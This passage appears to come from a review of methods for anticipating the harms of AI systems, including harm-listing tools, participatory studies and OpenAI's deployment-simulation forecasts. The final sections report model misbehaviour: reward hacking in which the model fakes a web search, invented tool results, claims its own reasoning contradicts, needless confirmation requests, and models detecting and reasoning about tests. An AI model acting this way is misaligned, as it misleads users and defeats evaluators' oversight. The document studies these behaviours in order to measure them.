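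In a test, 8 practitioners and 5 compliance experts read two reports about an app for improving meetings, one completed in the new format and one generic. They rated the new report as more complete and said it covered a broader range of impacts. The two reports contained nearly the same information, but the new one broke the intended use into parts, grouped the risks differently and added a list of benefits. The ratings therefore measure how complete a report seems to its readers, who did not have to find any harms themselves. With only 13 readers, small differences in the average ratings could be due to chance.

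A clear layout might hide a gap by making a report look thorough. Describing one intended use in detail does not reveal the unexpected uses people invent after release, so assessors need some way to think of those too.

### Lists generated by a language model

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024, *Farsight*) studied 42 Google employees who create prototypes by writing instructions for a language model. The employees' most common difficulty was imagining who might use a system and how. Farsight, the tool tested in the study, analyses the instructions and displays news reports about related AI incidents. It also generates a branching diagram of possible uses, the people each use could affect, and the harms those people could suffer. Developers can edit or delete anything in the diagram and add their own ideas.

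The experiment compared Farsight with a simpler version, Farsight Lite, and with a written guide. The guide combined Microsoft's questions about harm with a published list of 20 harm categories. Each participant completed three tasks:

- up to 10 minutes listing the harms of an email summariser without help
- up to 25 minutes on a detector of toxic text, using one of the three aids
- up to 10 minutes on an article summariser, again without help

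Fourteen people used each aid in the second task. Comparing the first and third tasks shows whether they had learned to find harms by themselves. On average, people listed 2.4 more harms after using Farsight and 3.0 more after using Farsight Lite. Those who used the written guide listed 0.1 fewer. The two increases were statistically significant, but Wang and colleagues tested each group's change against zero, not against the other groups' changes. They also tested people right after they used the aids, so the improvement may not last.

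In a fourth task, about a maths tutor, 28 of the participants tried a second aid. They listed about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the guide. This figure includes harms that the language model wrote and the participants only selected, so it is a weaker measure of people's own ability to identify harms.

Farsight also changed how people approached the task. At first, most started from technical faults, such as a wrong summary, but later more of them started from who would use the product and for what. The tool had the largest effect on whether they considered people affected indirectly and harms that lead to further harms.

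It is less clear whether the extra harms were serious. Seven people with experience in responsible AI rated the harms, three to each harm, without knowing which aid had produced them. Average likelihood and severity did not change significantly. But the raters hardly agreed. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For example, one participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, and the three raters scored the likelihood of this harm as 1, 4 and 3 out of 4. With so much disagreement, a real difference in severity could easily have gone unnoticed.

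With AHA!, we can compare a language model's ideas about harms directly with people's. Buçinca and colleagues collected 4,113 answers across five scenarios from 98 online workers and GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Only 7% of the answers were not meaningful, and most of those came from people. The table gives the average number of distinct types of harm for each affected group in three of the scenarios.

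| Scenario | People | GPT-3 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring employees' messages | 13.7 | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| Diagnosing disease | 8.2 | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| Hiring | 11.1 | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Combining GPT-3's answers with people's increased the variety in all five scenarios. Some of this increase would occur anyway, because the combined lists contained six answers to each question instead of three. But GPT-3 and people also tended to name different types of harm. Overall, GPT-3 gave more examples of poor service and harm to well-being, and people gave more examples of legal trouble and damaged reputations. The difference was significant in four scenarios and borderline in hiring.

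Nine responsible-AI professionals then reviewed the results. They found harms they thought they would have missed, but warned that users of the tool would have to review harms instead of thinking them up. Reviewing could take a long time, since there were more than 800 answers per scenario on average. They disagreed about whether developers should see the generated list at the start or only after making their own.

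*Privy* (2025) provides some evidence about the quality of assessments. In its experiment, 24 AI practitioners who were not privacy experts assessed product ideas with either a language-model tool or a template. Privacy experts judged the risks identified with the tool to be more relevant, more severe and more often correct, and the mitigation plans to be more effective and better suited to the risks.

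Language models have improved greatly since these experiments. A current model would probably write fewer nonsensical answers than GPT-3, but it would not necessarily predict more of the harms that later occur.

### Stories for reluctant assessors

People who volunteer for a study of responsible AI may already care about it, so Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, wanted to reach those who don't. They first observed a technology organisation where most data scientists regarded responsible AI work as irrelevant paperwork. One data scientist skipped the fairness section of a template, and another team filled in its assessment forms afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied.

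The researchers then built a tool that writes "sticky stories", short fictional accounts of severe and surprising harm from a practitioner's own product. In one example, maintenance software delays repairs to a building's accessible lift because few people use it. The lift breaks down and traps the disabled employee who depends on it. A language model produces the stories by combining types of harm with affected people, including people developers tend to overlook. It then rewrites the results to make them more surprising and concrete, and selects the most severe.

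In the experiment, 29 practitioners assessed their own projects against two fairness goals from Microsoft's guide. Everyone worked on one goal without stories. For the other goal, some saw sticky stories and the rest saw ordinary stories of similar length. The same model wrote both kinds, but it wrote the ordinary ones from a single simple prompt.

| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
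|---|---|---|
| Minutes without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed without stories | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed with stories | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New harm categories with stories | 0.31 | 1.38 |

Participants always did the task without stories first, so practice or tiredness could have affected their results on the second task. Both groups followed the same order, though, which makes the comparison between them more reliable. Ordinary stories did not increase the number of harms participants identified, and many participants only skimmed these stories. An example therefore seems to help only if it is interesting enough to make people stop and think.

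The result for variety needs more caution. Nahar and colleagues generated the sticky stories from harm types drawn partly from the AHA! study, and later used that study's categories to count how varied the participants' answers were. Participants who simply followed the stories would therefore tend to score well. The emphasis on drama also made the stories less relevant to the product. In a separate check, done mostly by a language model, 89% of the sticky stories were relevant, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones. Assessors who read such stories might give too much attention to spectacular harms and too little to common ones.

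Two months later, the researchers asked 25 of the participants what they had done since. Six people from the sticky-story group replied and described changes such as recruiting more diverse people for data collection. The three who replied from the other group reported little or no action. People who had made changes may have been more willing to answer, so these replies can't establish an effect.

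### Past incidents as prompts

A tool can also show assessors what has already gone wrong elsewhere. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) developed RiskRAG, which prepares a risk report for a particular AI model. It searches 2,672 model cards, which are developers' descriptions of their models, to find the most similar models. It also searches 649 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. A language model then adapts the risks from these sources to the new model, links them to likely uses and suggests mitigations. The report ranks risks higher if they have already caused real harm.

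In a first test, 50 developers compared RiskRAG's reports with the risk sections of ordinary model cards. They rated RiskRAG 4.46 out of 5 for covering a wide range of risks and the model cards 3.40, and 74% preferred RiskRAG.

A second test involved 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals. Each chose between two models for a task at a media company, such as writing subtitles. They explained their choice, read either a RiskRAG report or the original risk sections, and then reconsidered. They later repeated the exercise with different models and the other type of report. Developers and designers mentioned significantly more risks in their explanations after reading RiskRAG's reports. The difference for media professionals was not significant.

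This was partly a test of reading, because participants could copy risks from the report in front of them. It also does not show the effect of the incidents, because everyone read about a relevant incident before reconsidering, whichever report they received. RiskRAG's reports also differed from the ordinary ones in their structure, their links to specific uses and their advice on mitigation, any of which could explain the result.

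Developers and media professionals became less confident in their choice after reading the reports. Rao and colleagues connect this with more careful reasoning. The fall was larger with RiskRAG, but the difference between the two types of report was not statistically significant.

Past incidents help only if assessors can see how they apply to the product. Farsight's users rated its incident panel lower than its other features, partly because some articles had little to do with their product. For the maths tutor, Farsight showed general reports about chatbots inventing facts. *RiskLens* (2026) describes a possible improvement, which is to rank past incidents by how closely their technical, operational and user-related features match the new product's.

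### What the experiments measured

These studies use "better" to mean several different things. A longer list may contain less serious harms, and a varied one may be vague.

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Number of harms | Higher after Farsight (Wang and colleagues) and with sticky stories (Nahar and colleagues) |
| Variety | Higher with sticky stories, and when people's and a model's answers are combined (Buçinca and colleagues) |
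| Severity | No significant change after Farsight; higher with a language model in *Privy* |
| Specificity and clarity | Risks described more clearly with a language model in *Privy* |
| Whether the harm later occurred | Not measured |

The missing outcome is how many of the listed harms are later confirmed, and completeness depends on it. Suppose a team lists 10 harms of the benefits agency's chatbot without help, and 6 of them are among the 40 that reviewers later confirm. With a tool, the team lists 16, which would be a success in an experiment that only counts harms. If 12 of those 16 are among the 40, the tool has doubled the assessment's completeness, from 15% to 30%. If only the original 6 are, completeness has not changed and the designers have 6 more false alarms to investigate.

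Rao and colleagues tested how many of the risks that developers had listed in 215 popular model cards RiskRAG could reproduce. When it drew on the 10 most similar cards, it reproduced 75% of them. Only 20% of the risks it retrieved matched one on the card in question, but many of the rest may still have been relevant, because developers often leave risks out. Those omissions also limit the 75% figure as a measure of completeness, because a tool could reproduce every risk on the cards and still miss all the harms that no developer had written down.

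Most of these experiments could not test whether the predicted harms later occurred. The students' chatbot did not exist, so it could not harm anyone, and Farsight's users worked from short descriptions of features. Nahar and colleagues had participants assess real projects, but their follow-up survey asked about changes and conversations, not harms. Researchers could repeat that study, keep the lists of predicted harms, and compare them a year later with complaints, incidents and records of what the developers had changed.

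### How strong the support is for each feature

Explicit prompts about harms and affected groups have the most consistent support. Two studies with different participants and methods found that people name more of what a question mentions, and one of them deliberately varied the wording. This is good evidence that prompts redirect attention, but neither study shows that they increase the total number of real harms found.

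There is moderate support for having people edit AI-generated lists of harms. Farsight helped people find more harms, and experts judged the harms people found with Privy to be of higher quality, but both studies were small. A team that writes its own list before reading the generated one would at least preserve its independent ideas, although these experiments did not compare that order with the reverse.

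The case for incident examples is weaker, because no experiment isolated their effect. Sticky stories clearly affected effort and the number of harms identified, but they were fictional. A real incident involving a very similar product might work as well, but a loosely related news report probably would not.

Specifying the intended use has the least experimental support, since the evidence consists of students' complaints and readers' ratings. It still helps in practice, because assessors cannot answer many of the questions on the form without a stated use.

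## Studies of who takes part in an assessment

The same form can produce different lists of harms when different people fill it in. Few of the benefits agency's engineers will have lived on a benefit, so if they alone assess the chatbot, they may not consider what happens to a claimant who misses one payment. They also have reasons to keep the list short, since a long one could delay the launch or help somebody sue. Their shared training leads them to overlook the same harms, so comparing two engineers' lists would not reveal what both had missed.

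Barnett and Diakopoulos (2022), in *Crowdsourcing Impacts*, give similar reasons why designers' lists are narrow. They add that scientists who have to describe the social impact of their research tend to write only about its benefits. They propose asking several strangers as a remedy.

### Adding more people

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Five workers read a short description of each algorithm, rated how far they agreed that it could harm society, and explained their rating. Public bodies in the United States were using all of the algorithms. After discarding explanations that gave no real reason, the researchers had 2,560 explanations covering 745 algorithms. They used a statistical model to group these explanations by content, then merged the groups into 21 topics, such as privacy, financial costs and public safety.

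| Workers | Average number of topics | Added by the last worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | |
| 2 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 0.9 |

Five workers covered almost three times as many topics as one. Some of the additional topics were useful. The designers of an algorithm that selects factories for inspection had presumably considered risk and public safety, but some workers pointed out that if inspections closed factories unnecessarily, employees could lose their jobs and health insurance, and their mental health could suffer.

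But not all of the 21 topics were harms. Three only recorded whether a comment was positive, neutral or negative, and workers often mentioned others, such as efficiency, as benefits. Only bias, privacy and harmful results were plainly concerns about the algorithm. Each extra worker added about 0.3 of these, so an organisation would need roughly three more people to find each new concern. The figure for five workers also comes from only about 150 algorithms, because the rest had fewer usable explanations.

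Barnett and Diakopoulos compared the topics with six ethical concerns that other scholars had drawn from the research literature. The crowd clearly identified one of them, biased data, and touched on two more, inconclusive evidence and unfair outcomes. It missed these three:

- nobody may be able to understand how an algorithm reaches its result
- algorithms can transform society as a whole
- it can be hard to trace who is responsible for a harm

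The workers had seen only brief descriptions and tended to think on a small scale, and nobody had asked them about responsibility. Their 2,560 explanations left these gaps, so asking more workers the same question probably would not have filled them.

### What the public adds to experts' lists

In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 295 people in the United States from five ethnic groups and two age groups. The participants thought of uses for a present-day AI system and a more powerful future one, and chose the use they expected to change most. They then described what could go wrong if people misused the system or it worked badly. They also considered what society would gain or lose if nobody developed it.

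The participants named harms that were missing from a published expert framework, or described harms in more detail than it did. These included distrust in AI, distrust in institutions and stalled progress. One participant, for example, expected patients to lose trust in medical professionals. Experts more often raised environmental harms and the labour behind AI training data. Each list included harms missing from the other, which supports using both.

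Most of the added harms were mentioned by only a small share of participants. About 5% mentioned distrust in institutions when considering misuse, and a similar share did when considering poor performance. If 5% of people would raise a harm, a random group of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of 59 has a 95% chance. The survey cannot show how many of one system's harms the public would find, because each participant chose which use to assess, from translation to medicine.

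Other researchers have kept the topic fixed and varied who takes part. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, asked residents of EU countries to write a story of about 300 words, set five years in the future, in which generative AI harms the news environment. They removed stories that were off topic or probably written by a chatbot, which left 119. They coded 50 specific impacts, with the following counts.

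| Group | Stories | Impacts named | Named by no other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| News consumers | 35 | 33 | 11 |
| Technology developers | 43 | 30 | 5 |
| Content creators, such as journalists | 41 | 26 | 4 |

Only 9 of the 50 impacts, including job losses and false news, appeared in all three groups' stories. The developers' stories alone would have covered 60% of the 50. Harm to well-being came up mainly in consumers' stories, and mental harm came up only there. Security problems were rare and appeared mostly in developers' stories.

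Occupation does not explain all of the difference. Each group had to write about a main character from its own group, which would naturally lead consumers to write about personal distress. Any two groups of 40 people would also differ somewhat by chance. Most participants were white and well educated, so the combined list probably has gaps too.

A team may be able to identify a wider range of harms without inviting anyone else. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, studied 45 people, most of them with technical backgrounds. Some described the harms and benefits of a health product without help, some first read AI-written stories about it, and others discussed such stories with simulated experts. The researchers sorted the harms into 17 types and measured their spread with Shannon entropy, *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,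 where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in type *i*. Entropy was 2.33 without stories, 2.93 after reading and 3.70 after discussion, equivalent to about 5, 8 and 13 equally common types.

Without stories, 79% of the harms fell into three types: reduced health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and invasion of privacy. Cultural and political harms appeared only after discussion. However, participants could have repeated ideas from the stories or the simulated experts, and the two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately. The experiment had no group of patients, so it cannot show whether stories can replace asking patients.

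### How far experts agree

Replacing the engineers with experts on AI risk would not settle which risks to prioritize. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study had three rounds and covered 24 broad types of risk to society over five years.

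The experts each chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks appeared on 26.8% of the lists, more than any other risk, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random choices would have put each risk on 12.5% of the lists, so the experts agreed to some extent, but most of them left out even the most common choice.

The order also depended on how the researchers asked. Excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth when experts rated the severity of risks in their own fields. The five highest average severities were all between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. An organisation that consults two or three experts could therefore get very different priorities depending on whom it invites.

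The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of past cases from which to estimate a rate. They regard disagreement about who is vulnerable as largely factual, so better evidence, including evidence from monitoring, could reduce it. Disagreement about who should be responsible is largely about values, so incident data would not resolve it.

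The researchers gave the experts a list of 24 risks, so the study measures the experts' priorities and not their ability to discover harms. Almost four fifths of the panel came from Europe or North America, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI.

### The case against wider participation

A longer list may contain more false alarms. Barnett and Diakopoulos concede that their crowd may have made the list longer rather than better. None of the studies above compared people's predictions with later events.

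A simple vote is a poor way for organisers to filter the list. In *ECHO* (2025), crowd workers and a language model each choose up to two harms for a short scenario, and the researchers generally keep those that at least half of them choose. Suppose that 3 of 20 people on a panel use screen readers, and only these 3 notice that the chatbot's layout would lock them out. Only 15% of the panel would choose that concern, so a vote would drop it if other harms were more popular. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the same warning about majority votes on AI safety tests. It cites evidence that demographic groups rate the same responses differently, with men finding them less toxic than women do.

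Scoring harms on several criteria gives those that affect small groups a better chance of ranking highly. For *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), researchers had GPT-4 write stories about the 50 impacts from the European study. Members of the public rated each story for severity, plausibility, scale and how much it affected vulnerable people. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) then ranked the impacts in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, giving severity a weight of 0.4 and the other three ratings 0.2 each. A policy expert replaced three of the top ten with others that seemed easier to address through policy. The plausibility ratings are still only opinions about whether a harm will occur.

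Lay people may also lack the technical knowledge to assess a system, and the crowd did not mention algorithms that nobody can understand, which supports this objection. The best reply comes from fieldwork in Togo, where the government had used machine learning and mobile phone records to decide who would receive cash during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)* (Kahn and Kohli, 2024) reports that the first interviews with villagers went badly. When the interviewer asked them to imagine good and bad uses of phone data, many stared blankly and said they knew little about it.

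The researchers then explained the records with pictures and stories, and asked how people would feel if their spouse, household, village, government or researchers saw their data. The villagers now had plenty to say, and worried about what relatives and neighbours might learn, whereas privacy specialists had concentrated on surveillance, consent and the technical re-identification of individuals. The account gives no counts, but it shows that a badly chosen question can make people seem to know less than they do. For the benefits chatbot, claimants could describe the consequences of a wrong answer, while engineers could work out how often the system gives one. Kahn and Kohli also point out that nearly 60 specialists wrote the expert framework that *Particip-AI* used for comparison, without people whose expertise came from their own experience.

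The remaining objection is that these studies take time. Participants in Mun and colleagues' survey took a median of 25 minutes and were paid $9.67 an hour, so the 295 responses cost roughly $1,200 in wages. Most of the work is in preparing the study, collecting responses and analysing them. Kieslich and colleagues held two workshops and a pilot survey, collected stories for more than five weeks and then coded them by hand. An organisation can save time by reusing an existing public list, as the two later studies did, but a general list will not cover the details of its own system. For a small project, asking five people from different backgrounds may be a reasonable compromise, since most of the gain in the crowd study came from the first few people.

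Participants can propose responses to harms as well as name them. Barnett and colleagues asked members of the public to say who should do what about each impact. Other participants then rated the 228 distinct proposals that remained after cleaning. The researchers intended the results to inform policy-makers rather than replace them.

### Who controls the information

Inviting more people to take part in an assessment helps less if the organisation decides what they can see. In Saeri and colleagues' study, experts judged users and other affected people the most vulnerable to AI risks, but considered governments and developers of general-purpose AI the most responsible for addressing them. Developers also know the most about their systems.

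*An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, by the legal scholar Selbst, starts from how little outsiders know about the choices made in designing a system. For example, a company that builds software to select job applicants has to turn the idea of a good employee into something a computer can predict, such as sales, years in the job or performance reviews. Each choice favours different applicants. An outsider who sees only the finished product does not know which alternatives the company tested or why it rejected them.

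An effective assessment therefore needs the company's cooperation, which gives the company discretion over what it investigates and records. But the company wants to make a profit and avoid lawsuits, and a frank record of possible discrimination could help a rejected applicant win one. Selbst concludes that a legal duty to assess will lead to better designs mainly in firms that already feel a social obligation. Others may do only what the law requires. This is broadly consistent with the behaviour of the data scientists described earlier, whose team filled in its forms afterwards to satisfy clients.

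Selbst is more optimistic about the documents. Even incomplete records can help regulators learn how design choices lead to harm and write better rules later. An applicant who sues could also use them to show that the company had ignored a fairer alternative. So an assessment could be useful even if it did little to improve the product.

Hiring an outside assessor only partly solves the problem. If the company pays, the assessor depends on it for income and may want a reputation for being easy to work with. Selbst sees early signs of this among firms that audit algorithms. A regulator could choose and pay the assessor instead, but the assessor would still need access to the design records.

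None of these studies compared self-assessment with independent assessment of the same system, so the size of the difference is unknown, and either kind could in principle report more of the harms. Suppose the company's own team recognises 24 of a product's 40 harms but leaves 6 embarrassing ones out of its report, giving a completeness of 45%. An independent assessor without access to the design records recognises only 20 but reports them all, which gives 50%. With access to those records, the assessor might also recognise some harms that only the company's team noticed.

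## Forecasts made before release and checked against real use

A company that already runs a chatbot can use its record of what people asked the previous version, which most assessors lack, to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. It can then release the model and count how often it does. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Unlike the experiments with forms and tools, their study measured the same behaviours in the same way before and after release. However, it measured only what the model wrote, not how that affected the people who read it.

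### How to simulate a release

The method, called deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the instructions for the language model that grades the replies, and record how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
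5. After release, they apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose the benefits agency wants to change the model behind its chatbot. The new model answers 50,000 questions from old conversations and misstates the eligibility rules in 100 answers, so the agency forecasts 200 errors per 100,000 replies. If the real rate is 300, the forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. A forecast of 450 would have been wrong by the same factor.

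Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate, help with violent crime and encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine concern misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend, such as inventing the result of a web search.

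The rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use, because the sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

### What the simulation predicted correctly

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The researchers made it by simulating both the old and the new model and comparing how often the behaviour occurred in each, so that errors common to both simulations would largely cancel out. They then compared the results with those from OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved.

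This test covers nine of the harmful-content categories. Over three changes of model, real rates in these categories rose or fell at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right about the direction of 84% of changes this large.

The two methods gave opposite forecasts for help with violent wrongdoing. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the share of unsafe answers to the difficult prompts rose from 2.1% to 2.9%, which suggested that the new model was worse. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 26.2 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies, and in real use it fell from 24.9 to 15.9.

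Three of the test's six errors concerned extremism. Every model scored perfectly on those prompts, so the test could not detect any change, even though the real rate rose almost sixfold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation's advantage did not extend to small changes. In the 14 cases where the rate changed less than 1.5-fold, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts were right 9 times. Nine of the 13 larger changes also came from releases that the researchers studied in retrospect.

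Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. It also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is perfect. But some categories are a hundred times as common as others in every release, so repeating the old rates would probably give a high correlation too.

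The table gives three of the better forecasts for GPT-5.4 and three of the worse ones, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
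| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

### The assumption that nothing changes

A developer could skip the simulation and assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Before GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues publicly registered the hypothesis that their simulation would be more accurate than this assumption. The results did not support the hypothesis. If the two methods were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about 66% of the time (p = 0.66).

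For this comparison, they scored each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were right. If the forecast rate is *p* and the real rate is *r*, the score is −[*r* ln *p* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *p*)], and a lower score is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average.

Common behaviours affect this average most. The simulation's poor forecast for false statements of fact worsened its average so much that it would have won the comparison without that category. Its excellent forecast for invented tool results improved the average by almost as much. Because so few categories decide the outcome, the test shows neither that the simulation is better nor that it is useless.

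The simulation was closer to the real rate than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. Before release, though, a developer knows only which changes the simulation predicts. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from the previous model's real rate by at least 1.5-fold. Five of those rates then moved in the predicted direction and three moved the other way. This is a harsher test than comparing two simulations, because the simulation's errors do not cancel out, but it is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know the actual rate.

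The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. After looking, they found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods.

| Version of the analysis | p-value against no change | p-value against difficult prompts |
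|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, real rates still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Revised forecasts, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts OpenAI made before release were not significantly more accurate than estimates from difficult prompts or the assumption that nothing would change. The revised forecasts did beat the estimates from difficult prompts, but Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirming their hypothesis, because they corrected the figures after seeing the results. One error was listing the previous model's rate of false statements as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look much worse than it was. Readers can judge this only because the team registered its plans and published each version.

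### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for a behaviour OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a calculation and then behaves as though it had searched for information. A user could easily trust such an answer too much. OpenAI classes the behaviour as reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the developers wanted.

Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT conversations from these releases. When they later audited a simulated release of GPT-5.1, they concluded that the audit would have exposed the behaviour before the real release. Nobody would have needed to anticipate it, so a simulation can sometimes find harms that assessors fail to imagine.

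The evidence that an audit before release can find new misaligned behaviours is one success in hindsight. The researchers already knew about calculator hacking when they ran the audit, and it was the most common misaligned behaviour they measured in GPT-5.1. A single success is too little to estimate what share of new behaviours an audit would find, especially rarer ones. The list of known behaviours also came partly from automated audits of real conversations, so a behaviour that both kinds of audit overlooked would not be counted as a miss.

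For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. If the behaviour had been new in GPT-5.4 and OpenAI had replayed 200,000 conversations, the audit would have had 3 or 4 examples to find at the simulated rate, compared with about 70 at the real rate.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any large difference in rates had to come from the simulated environment, which proved to be the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the biggest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspected the software that generated the replies, which differed from the software that served real users, and they have since corrected the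 difference.

The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers concluded that no new kind of misalignment occurred more than about 3 times per 100,000 conversations, but they assumed that the audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations.

OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of an automated monitor of coding work inside the company. Researchers took serious real cases and removed the relevant type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, as if it were still unknown. The monitor still rated 95% of the cases at least moderately severe, but it put fewer than half at the level that human reviewers mainly check. An unfamiliar problem could therefore be in the records without anyone reading about it.

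### Why ordinary tests can mislead

Williams and colleagues give three reasons why ordinary tests predict real use poorly. One is narrow coverage, since a collection without any prompts about calculator hacking can't be used to measure how often it happens.

Testers choose prompts because they are difficult, so a model can fail far more often in tests than in real use. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of the difficult harassment prompts, but the rate in real conversations was 63.4 per 100,000, or about 0.06%. The test measures how well the model handles hard cases, which a developer needs to know when a single failure could be serious. It does not measure how often such cases arise, or whether a new model has become worse at the easier ones.

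The third reason is that models can often tell when they are being tested. In a fresh session, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also monitored its written reasoning for remarks about being tested and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how people oversee or grade it.

| Share of transcripts | Ordinary tests | Real conversations |
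|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test by the detector | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Metagaming in the model's reasoning | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Stated awareness of an alignment test | 1.2–26.8%, alignment tests only | 0.018% |

The detector often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. Simulated conversations looked much more like real ones, and the detector classed 5.1% of them as tests.

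The researchers directly asked the detector to look for signs of a test, so its success does not prove that a model behaves differently in one. The model's reasoning is more worrying, because its remarks about being tested seemed to affect its decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations. The test results may therefore understate how often it misbehaves in use.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap between tests and use as a general problem for AI developers. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. They concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. A developer could therefore miss a dangerous capability as well as bad behaviour.

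The difficult prompts probably did worse than the simulation because they were chosen after earlier models had failed on them, and a new model may fail on different ones. Test recognition doesn't explain the gap, since these prompts also came from real conversations and should have looked natural to the model.

Models may also notice signs that they are in a simulation. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* points out that models mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly. Models apparently make such remarks in real use too, so removing all of them would make a simulation less realistic.

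### Organisations without millions of conversations

The method needs records of earlier use, which a company launching its first chatbot doesn't have and an outside auditor usually cannot see. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Its creators offered people free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish their conversations.

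Forecasts based on WildChat were less accurate than those based on OpenAI's recent private data, with an average error of 2.44-fold compared with 1.75-fold. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor could use them as a rough warning, but they are not reliable enough for a close decision.

Outsiders also lack the model's full written reasoning, which the graders use to detect deception. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, although this difference could be due to chance. The results may be worse for other companies' models, since WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT.

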